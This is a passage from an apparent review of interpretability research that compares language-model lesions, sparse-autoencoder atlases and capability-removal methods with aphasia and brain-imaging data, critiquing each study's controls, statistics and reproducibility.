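Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, started from the symptoms of aphasia instead. They trained copies of two related models, the ordinary OLMo and the mixture-of-experts OLMoE, on transcripts from people with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia. They ranked the components by how much each contributed to this training, then replaced the weights of up to the top 2% with random values. They tested the damaged models on the parts of the Western Aphasia Battery that can be given as text. The full battery is a standard clinical test scored out of 100, with 93.8 as the boundary between aphasia and normal language.

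The undamaged models scored about 94. Damaging the chosen components lowered the scores more than the same amount of random damage. In OLMo, damaging the components chosen for Broca's aphasia lowered the scores about as much as damaging those chosen for Wernicke's aphasia, while in OLMoE, damaging the Wernicke's components lowered them more. Wang and colleagues conclude that mixture-of-experts models separate the two types of aphasia better.

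The score measures an impairment's severity, however, not its type. The evidence about types consists mainly of sample answers. After the damage meant to cause Broca's aphasia, OLMoE answered "How are you today?" with only "Yes". Such a short answer is consistent with Broca's aphasia, but many other kinds of damage could produce it. A separate classifier recognised the intended type in 80 to 95% of a set of outputs, but these came from the copies trained on patients' transcripts, not from the damaged models.

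Random components are also a weak control, because the components a model uses to imitate a patient are probably important for producing any English. A better control would be to train a third copy on the speech of healthy people and damage the components that contribute most to imitating it.

Even with better controls, searching for a lesion that produces a particular symptom gives weaker evidence than observing the symptom without looking for it, because a search through many lesions can find a match by chance. Suppose that one lesion in 1,000 happens to produce text that resembles Broca's aphasia. A researcher who tries 4,000 lesions has a 98% chance of finding at least one, even if no part of the model functions like Broca's area. One way to check a match is to give the damaged model a new prompt and see whether it shows the same type of aphasia.

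*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports such a check. The researchers had 11 models tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, types of aphasia and "model scrambles", the garbled text typical of broken models. They then switched off more and more attention heads until the classifier gave the target class a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that did not need to be off to reach that threshold.

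The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). With 101 heads switched off, Llama-2-13B's story became "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me." But on other prompts, the lesions aimed at Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia produced the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers. They still did general damage, and the typical lesioned model got 4 of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, down from 8.5. In the typical case, the lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia shared 54% of the heads in the smaller set. Overall, they shared about three times as many heads as chance would produce. One would expect the opposite if each type of aphasia came from damage to its own region.

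Steering carried over to new prompts better than lesions did. The researchers steered intact models along the difference between their average activity on patients' transcripts and on healthy people's. The classifier assigned the intended type of aphasia to 67 of 153 answers, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. The models can evidently represent and reproduce the style of each type. But an actor can imitate aphasia too, so this does not show that the models would break down as a damaged brain does.

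The steering directions also did not isolate what the lesions had broken. Removing a lesion's own direction moved the answer away from the target in 53 of 54 cases, but 52 of the new answers were scrambled. Removing a random direction moved it away from the target in 50 or 51 cases.

### Matching individual patients

Other researchers have compared models with individual patients, using the Philadelphia Naming Test, in which people name 175 pictures. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that accepts images. They altered one layer at a time and tried 4,000 combinations of layer, extent and strength. For each of 278 patients, they looked for a combination that made the model produce seven kinds of response, such as correct names, related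 words ("moth" for "butterfly") and invented words, in proportions similar to the patient's. They counted a proportion as matching if the difference between model and patient was no larger than the typical difference between two tests of the same patient.

They matched all seven proportions for 79.5% of the patients and at least six for 97.8%. Simulations suggested that this was better than chance. However, the model made too few formal errors, which are real words that only sound like the target, such as "mat" for "cat". The matches also provide little evidence about functional regions, because when the researchers confined the noise to units that a localiser had identified as active during naming, the share of good matches changed by only about one percentage point.

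Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, tried to connect the same model's errors to places in the brain. From a database of 410 patients, they used 214 for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They fitted regressions that predict the damage in 24 brain areas from a patient's errors, then put the damaged model's errors into these regressions to get predicted brain lesions. They compared these predictions with the average lesions of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the average lesions of five random patients.

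The similar patients were the better match in 67.1% of 1,987 noise settings for picture naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion. Chance would give about 50% for each. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for picture naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

This test would be hard to fail because the researchers fitted the regressions to the same patients. For any set of errors, the regressions predict roughly the lesions of people who make such errors. Randomly generated errors should therefore also pass if they resemble those of some patients. The result shows that patients' errors carry information about their lesions, but it shows hardly anything about how LLaVA is organised.

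Fridriksson and colleagues accept a similar point about their anatomical finding. The model's errors of meaning predicted damage in the brain's lower language pathway and its errors of sound predicted damage in the upper one, but the researchers say this split may come from the patient data. Two of them also own stakes in companies that hold patents related to the method.

### Are the same pictures difficult?

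A model can match a patient's proportions of errors and still fail on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether the same pictures cause the same errors. They derived their predictions from LLaVA's design before comparing it with patients. In a standard account of speech, a person first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. LLaVA must also choose between words with related meanings, but it produces tokens and has no stage that assembles sounds.

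The researchers predicted agreement for correct answers and for three kinds of error that arise when a speaker selects a word. They predicted no agreement for formal errors or for invented words that sound nothing like the target. They made no firm prediction for invented words that sound like it, or for failures to answer.

The comparison covered 88 patients and about 37 million naming attempts by the model. All six predictions were right. In the two categories expected to disagree, the correlations across pictures were 0.110 and 0.084, neither of them significant. In the other six, including the two left open, they ranged from 0.32 to 0.50. The two weak correlations are unlikely to be due to patients making too few errors of those kinds. Among the 278 patients in the earlier study, formal errors made up about 20 of 175 responses on average. Errors related to the target in both sound and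 meaning made up fewer than two, yet the model and the patients agreed on those.

This is the most persuasive of the damage studies because it tested a specific theory's predictions about where the resemblance should stop. One of the two negative predictions was not entirely new, however, since the earlier study had found that LLaVA makes few formal errors. The agreement is moderate, accounting for roughly 10 to 25% of the variation between pictures. Some of this agreement may come from the pictures, because an unusual object or an unclear drawing would be difficult for almost any system. Comparing pictures that are equally clear and whose names are equally common would show how much agreement remains without these differences.

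### Predicting brain activity

An encoding model predicts a person's brain activity from a description of what the person is hearing. Sun and colleagues used scans of eight people who listened to long autobiographical stories. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which changes a few seconds after the neurons become active. The researchers gave Gemma2-2B the same words, recorded the activity of its 270 parcels, and predicted the signal y in each brain area at time t as

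ŷ(t) = sum over parcels p and delays d of w(p, d) × x(p, t − d)

where x is a parcel's activity and w is a weight. They chose the weights on most of the stories by ridge regression, which minimises

sum of (y − ŷ)² + λ × sum of w²

The second term keeps the weights small to prevent the model from overfitting to noise in the scans. The researchers then predicted the responses to a held-out story, "Where There's Smoke", and correlated the predictions with the measured signal.

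Averaged over ten language-related brain areas, predictions based on the parcels had a correlation of 0.407 with the measured signal. The correlation was 0.367 for Gemma2-2B's own hidden states, the best standard set of features; 0.219 for BERT, an older language model; and 0.123 for the rate at which words occurred. The parcels therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in the signal and the hidden states for about 13%. The gains were largest in areas that combine information over longer stretches of a story, and prediction was less accurate in areas that process sights, sounds and movement.

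The comparison used eight listeners and one test story, so it is uncertain whether the advantage would hold for other people or stories. The published error bars do not resolve this, because they measure variation between brain areas, not between listeners or stories.

The gain may also come from having fewer predictors. The hidden states have 2,304 numbers at each position and the parcels have 270, so it is easier to fit reliable weights for the parcels to a limited number of scans. Sun and colleagues treat this compactness as a strength of the map, but 270 random groups of SAE features, or the hidden states compressed to 270 numbers, might produce the same gain.

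Their second scanning experiment suggests that this matters. Ten people made a series of choices, and the researchers compressed the inputs before fitting the weights. The parcels then reached 0.355, barely ahead of 0.344 for the best hidden-state features. The task was different too, so compression may not be the only reason for the smaller gap.

Some brain activity can be predicted without any map of a model's contents. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori (2026) combined SAE features with surprisal, a measure of how unexpected each word is. In scans of eight people listening to 200 sentences, surprisal alone predicted activity in the frontal language areas relatively well. The comparisons in NeuroCogMap did not include surprisal as a separate predictor, so some of the parcels' success could come from tracking it.

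Lepori also found that a common set of features predicted responses in all areas of the language network, and that the most general features predicted brain responses best. Neither result suggests that separate parts of a model correspond to separate language areas. The second result also suggests that NeuroCogMap may lose some of the features most useful for predicting brain responses, because it excludes the least selective features before it forms parcels.

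Sun and colleagues looked for matches between particular parcels and brain areas. They compared the parcels' descriptions with descriptions of each area's functions from a large collection of earlier scanning studies. The ten parcels that best predicted an area generally had descriptions closer to its functions than the ten worst. In one case, an area associated with remembering past events matched a parcel for recalling people and things. The result is suggestive, but it depends on parcel descriptions written by a language model that was told to use terms from neuroscience.

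The researchers also used the parcels to refine a model of human decisions. In the task, people choose between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice, and learn which choices bring rewards. A standard model of this behaviour has 5 adjustable parameters. Using summaries of Gemma2-2B's parcel activity, GPT-5.2 proposed a version with 24. On two sets of participants left out of the search, the new version lowered (improved) the Akaike information criterion from 268.77 to 262.45 and from 478.29 to 465.95. This criterion adds 2 points for each parameter, but the researchers refitted all the parameters to all of each new participant's choices, which gives the larger model more room to fit noise. With about 250 and 400 trials per person, the 5-parameter model would score better by roughly 60 points in both sets on the stricter Bayesian information criterion. An extension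 proposed without the parcels had 18 parameters and scored 268.73 and 473.53 on the Akaike criterion, so the parcels may have suggested useful ideas. A better test would be to predict choices not used to fit the parameters.

### What a resemblance would show

If better experiments found a close match between a model's parcels and areas of the brain, the match could arise because both systems solve the same problem. For example, any system that names pictures has to choose between "dog" and "cat", and will probably confuse them more often than "dog" and "ladder". If the shared task explained the match, some divisions would depend on the task and not on biology. But the model and the brain could still make the choice in very different ways.

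Human writing could also produce a match by itself. People write about dogs and cats in similar contexts, and use different words for feelings than for falling objects. A model trained to predict this text will learn many of the distinctions people make, whether or not its mechanism resembles theirs. To separate this effect from that of the task, researchers could train models of the same design on different material, such as human text and artificial languages with an unfamiliar structure, and compare both with the brain.

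The researchers' categories can also make the two systems look alike. Han and colleagues separated four domains in language models using distinctions that neuroscientists already draw in the brain. A clinical checklist contains only symptoms seen in people, so researchers who use one must either leave out a failure that no person has or give it the nearest human label. The classifier with a class for scrambled text partly avoids this problem. Human experts had judged the outputs of earlier methods for inducing aphasia to be scrambled rather than aphasic, but a classifier with classes only for healthy and aphasic speech would have had to label them as one or the other.

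Differences that a theory predicts are more informative than a general likeness. Yang and colleagues attribute the lack of agreement between LLaVA and patients on sound errors to LLaVA having no stage that assembles sounds. Researchers could test this by damaging that stage in a model that names pictures aloud and builds each word from its sounds. If the explanation is right, the damage should cause formal errors on the same pictures that cause them in patients.

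## Would another method, or another run, draw the same map?

A map of a language model depends partly on choices that have nothing to do with the model, such as the random numbers used to start a search. If two researchers make these choices differently and get different maps, they can learn little about the model from the parts where the maps disagree.

### Repeating the search for heads

Bair and colleagues ran their search for mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B three times at each of three budgets. They compared the results with a ranking that they made by switching off all 1,024 heads one at a time. The table shows what share of the top heads in that ranking the search also put at the top, and how many points the GSM8K score fell without the five heads it chose:

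| Evaluations | Top 2 recovered | Top 5 recovered | Top 10 recovered | Loss on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 40.6 |
| 200 | 67% | 40% | 27% | 44.1 |
| 300 | 67% | 53% | 27% | 52.4 |

Five heads picked at random would recover about 0.5% of the top five, so the search does far better than chance. But with 100 evaluations it misses half of the top two and two-thirds of the top five. Bair and colleagues think this does little harm, because removing just two heads lowers the score by 35 points. The other heads on any list are of minor importance, and two methods are likely to disagree about them.

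This explanation is mostly right, but the runs did not always find even those two heads. With five top heads and three runs, there were 15 possible finds, and the runs made only a third of them, or five. If every run had found both important heads, the total would have been at least six. Missing one changes the result little because the other accounts for most of the damage by itself. The head that one search ranked first, which was one of the two, accounted for a 28.1-point drop alone.

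The lists for programming agree even less. Three methods each found a set of five heads whose removal lowered performance, by 20.0, 17.0 and 16.0 points, but the three sets share only one head, in layer 24. Either that head causes most of the loss, or the skill depends about equally on quite different sets of heads. Removing only the shared head would show which explanation is right.

The published lists are worth checking before reuse. The same hazardous-knowledge heads are listed for Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, including heads in layers 29 and 31, but Llama-3.2-3B has only 28 layers.

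### Redrawing NeuroCogMap

Sun and colleagues redrew their atlas of Gemma2-2B under 16 settings. They compressed the features' response profiles to keep 75, 80, 85 or 90% of the variation, and ran the clustering for 30, 50, 70 or 100 rounds. To compare two atlases, they matched each parcel with the most similar parcel in the other atlas and divided the number of features in both parcels by the number in either parcel. The average overlap was 0.786, and every pair of atlases agreed more than atlases with randomly shuffled features did.

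That average makes the atlas look more stable than it is. Changing only the number of rounds gave an overlap of 0.999, because the clustering had already settled after 30 rounds. The atlases at 85% and 90% were also virtually identical. The 16 settings therefore produced only three distinct atlases:

| Atlases compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| 75% and 80% | 0.663 |
| 75% and 85 or 90% | 0.642 |
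| 80% and 85 or 90% | 0.725 |

The published atlas uses 80%. For two parcels of the same size, an overlap of 0.725 means they share about 84% of their features, so roughly one feature in six ends up elsewhere after a small technical change. That is respectable agreement for a clustering of 25,968 features into 270 groups. The perfect match between 85% and 90% is harder to explain, since extra detail should move at least a few borderline features. A cap on the number of dimensions may have given both settings the same input.

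Sun and colleagues did not report varying the choices that might matter more, such as the texts, the SAEs or the clustering's random starting groups. Varying the starting groups would be the easiest further test, and clustering methods of this kind often give different results from different starting groups.

They also asked whether the three models have similar parcels. For each parcel in one model, an embedding model picked the five most similar descriptions in another, and GPT-OSS-20B rated those five. The match was the parcel with the highest score

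H = 0.4 × E + 0.6 × J

where E is the similarity of the descriptions and J is GPT-OSS-20B's rating. Sun and colleagues then tested the matches on activity. They fitted a straight line that predicts one parcel's activity from its partner's on some sentences, and checked the predictions on other sentences. Matched parcels did substantially better than random pairs.

The researchers chose the matches by description and tested them on activity, so the matches could have failed the test. The result shows that both models have groups of features that respond to, say, arithmetic text. But the researchers drew both atlases using much the same datasets, and most language models will have some features for each kind of text in them. Comparing each match with the next-best match, instead of with a random parcel, would show whether the correspondence is more specific than that.

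### What people made of the labels

Language models wrote the parcels' descriptions and judged the matches, so Sun and colleagues had three people with undergraduate training in computer science check samples of the work without seeing the automated labels or scores.

By majority vote, reviewers accepted 52 of the 60 parcel descriptions, partly accepted four and rejected two. They reached no majority on the other two. They compared each description with the texts that activated the parcel most, which were also the main evidence GPT-OSS-20B used to write it. Their approval therefore shows only that the descriptions summarise those texts well.

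The three also judged 100 matched pairs of parcels from the two Gemma models. They called 53 pairs identical, 24 partly similar and 21 different. The sample included no unmatched pairs, so we can't tell how these counts compare with chance. Some random pairs would look similar too, because one atlas has six or more parcels for retrieving facts.

Finally, people labelled 570 model answers as normal or failed. Excluding unclear cases, their labels matched the automated ones on 94% of the answers in both the hallucination and refusal tests, 79% in the sycophancy test and 64% in the bias test. Most disagreements about bias involved answers that went against a stereotype, which people often labelled biased. The bias detectors that reproduce the automated labels almost perfectly can therefore still disagree with people about a third of the time.

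### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

NeuroCogMap uses one published SAE for each layer it covers. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Two SAEs with about 131,000 features each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. They recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model really uses.

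Smaller SAEs are much more repeatable. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) retrained an SAE with just 15 features five times and found matches for 93.3% of them. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared three sizes in between, and Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2:

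| Features in the SAE | Found again in another run | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.3% | *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* |
| 512 | 91.8% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| 16,384 | about 75% | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* |
| about 131,000 | 30% | Paulo and Belrose |

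The rows differ in model and data as well as size. The SAEs behind NeuroCogMap have 16,384 features per layer for the Gemma models and 32,768 for Llama-3.1-8B. At those sizes, a sizeable minority of features, or even half, might not reappear in another run.

The features that reappear across runs seem to be the more important ones. In the main experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many. Since NeuroCogMap leaves out rarely active features, it probably excludes more of the unstable ones.

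Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different runs occupy much the same region of the model's activations. Two SAEs can describe the same plane using different but equally correct pairs of directions. To test whether this could cause the instability, they made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

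A parcel is a group of features, and it could be repeatable even if its individual features are not, provided that each run finds some set of features for the same region. Sun and colleagues could test this by training new SAEs, repeating the clustering and comparing which sentences activate each parcel.

Repeatable features may still not be meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version nearly matched ordinary SAEs when a language model had to predict from a feature's description which texts would activate it (0.87 against 0.90). It also did about as well at changing one fact while preserving others (0.73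 against 0.72), such as changing Paris's country to Japan but keeping its language as French.

Training can still shape a direction considerably under the 0.8 cosine limit, because the direction can be the sum of a random part of length 0.8 and a learned part of length 0.6. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training does contribute something. But random directions still do surprisingly well on tests that are supposed to show that an SAE has found real features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of those tests, not of SAEs themselves.

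The same control would be useful for NeuroCogMap, because Sun and colleagues did not compare their parcels with parcels built from SAEs with random directions. Retraining is another check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many features still received convincing descriptions, but few reappeared in other runs.

### Capabilities that cut across components

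All of these tests assume that heads, neurons or features are the right units for a map. In *SCALPEL*, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026) dispute this for whole components. Removing one component may damage other capabilities that depend on it and still leave the target capability partly working, because a capability can be spread over many components. Fu and colleagues instead look for a small change to the model's weights, wherever it is needed, that weakens one capability.

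Each layer of the models they studied has seven large weight matrices. SCALPEL leaves a matrix W as it is and adds a trained correction to its output:

h = Wx + (α/r) × BAx

Here x is the input, α sets the strength and r, the rank, is 2. A reduces the input to two numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. The correction therefore depends on only two directions in the input, however large W is. If W has 2,048 rows and columns, the correction has 8,192 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W.

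Training minimises

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer) + penalties

For the prompt "Translate 'hello' to French", the right answer is "bonjour" and the wrong one might be "adios". Fu and colleagues say they want the model to give both answers equal probability, but the loss keeps falling after the wrong answer becomes more probable than the right one. The most important penalty grows when the correction changes how the model processes ordinary text. The other penalties keep A and B small and push many of their entries towards zero.

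They compared SCALPEL with eight methods that locate important components, to which they then added noise. These are some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and the last column is its average accuracy on 24 kinds of task:

| Target and method | Loss on target (points) | Perplexity | Accuracy on 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | – | 11.1 | 50% |
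| Mary and John sentences, SCALPEL | 43 | 11.2 | 49% |
| Mary and John sentences, attribution patching | 30 | 19.7 | 25% |
| Mary and John sentences, restoring damaged activity | 38 | 104 | 4% |
| Moral reasoning, SCALPEL | 28 | 11.1 | 50% |
| Moral reasoning, attribution patching | 22 | 12.4 | 47% |

SCALPEL clearly does less collateral damage, but the comparison is uneven because its training explicitly protects ordinary text and adding noise does not. Training the same kind of correction inside the components each rival selected would test whether the rivals chose the wrong places or noise is a crude tool. The target tests are also small, with 20 to 40 questions each. On translation, SCALPEL led the best rival by two percentage points, or about one question.

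In this comparison, Fu and colleagues also limited every method, including SCALPEL, to the ten most important components. If intervening on ten components is enough to weaken a capability, the capability may be less spread out than they argue. The five mathematics heads that Bair and colleagues found also suggest this. The argument against locating capabilities in whole components applies better to the small networks that Saha and colleagues studied, because separating two tasks there took combinations of neurons.

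Corrections of higher rank generally removed less, which Fu and colleagues take as further support. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 21 points, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by 3. But a rank-8 correction can do everything a rank-2 correction can, so its smaller effect must come from the training, not from the number of dimensions common sense occupies. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-2 change is "not necessarily the unique or minimal causal representation".

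### Where a function is and where to change it

Fu and colleagues also use SCALPEL to map capabilities, treating layers with larger corrections as more important for each one. This measure of importance peaks in early layers for tasks about the forms of words, in middle to late layers for reasoning tasks, and later still for creative tasks. However, the layers where training most easily changes a behaviour may not be the ones that normally produce it.

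In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues showed, as Bair and colleagues note, that editing the weights where researchers have located a behaviour is not always the best way to change that behaviour. Knowing which layer seemed to store a fact did little to help predict which layer could be edited successfully.

The residual stream makes this less surprising. Suppose a model retrieves the location of the Eiffel Tower in layer 17. An edit in layer 5 could change how the model represents the tower, so that layer 17 retrieves "Rome". An edit in layer 25 could replace the retrieved "Paris" with "Rome". Both edits would change the answer, even though neither is in the layer where the model retrieves the fact.

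So whether an edit succeeds or fails does not show whether a behaviour has been located correctly. The best place to intervene is sometimes also where the behaviour is located, as with the heads that Chen and colleagues found for sycophancy, but researchers have to establish this separately for each behaviour.

### When later components compensate

Ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the model may compensate for it. Suppose an early head normally adds 3 to the score for the correct verb, and a later head adds only 1 because the residual stream already favours that verb. If a researcher removes the early head, the later one may add 3 instead of 1. The score then falls from 4 to 3, so the early head seems to contribute 1 rather than 3. Researchers call this compensation self-repair.

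Compensation differs from the redundancy in Edin and colleagues' firing squad example, where both soldiers shoot anyway. With compensation, the second soldier shoots only if the first does not. To tell the two apart, a researcher can remove the early head while holding the later ones at their normal activity. If the score now falls by 3, the later heads had been compensating.

Some compensation needs no backup component. Before a transformer produces a token, it rescales the residual stream to a standard length. If the stream consists of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 4 and 3, its total length is 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the smaller contribution to 0.6. If a researcher removes the larger contribution, the smaller one is rescaled to 1 instead and has more influence than before, although nothing in the model has responded to the damage.

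Because of self-repair, a map made by removing one component at a time will tend to understate the importance of components that have backups. Self-repair may also help explain how well models tolerated the loss of whole layers in Lad and colleagues' experiments.

### More than one correct map

When a model can perform a task in two ways, there may be no single right answer. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient circuit will keep one way and discard the other, and slightly different examples could reverse the choice. Classifiers have the same problem with correlated neurons, as in the search for hallucination neurons.

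Two maps can therefore share few parts and both be accurate. Researchers can check for this by testing each circuit in place of the other. This test revealed a similarity among Hanna and colleagues' grammatical circuits that was not apparent from their shared edges. Maps can also differ because the methods measure different things. For example, a probe would put school subjects on the map, even though Armstrong and colleagues could not cleanly remove them from the model.

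### Which models have been mapped

Most of the maps describe open-weight models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, released mainly in 2024. Fu and colleagues included some newer ones, such as Qwen3, but none with more than 9 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues say that tests on larger models, other designs and other post-training methods are needed to find out which parts of their map are general.

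Researchers have studied mixture-of-experts models much less, despite tests such as the one on Command A+. These models also make self-repair harder to rule out. Removing an expert changes the residual stream, which can cause routers in later layers to send a token to different experts. The damaged model may therefore not use the same parts as the intact one.
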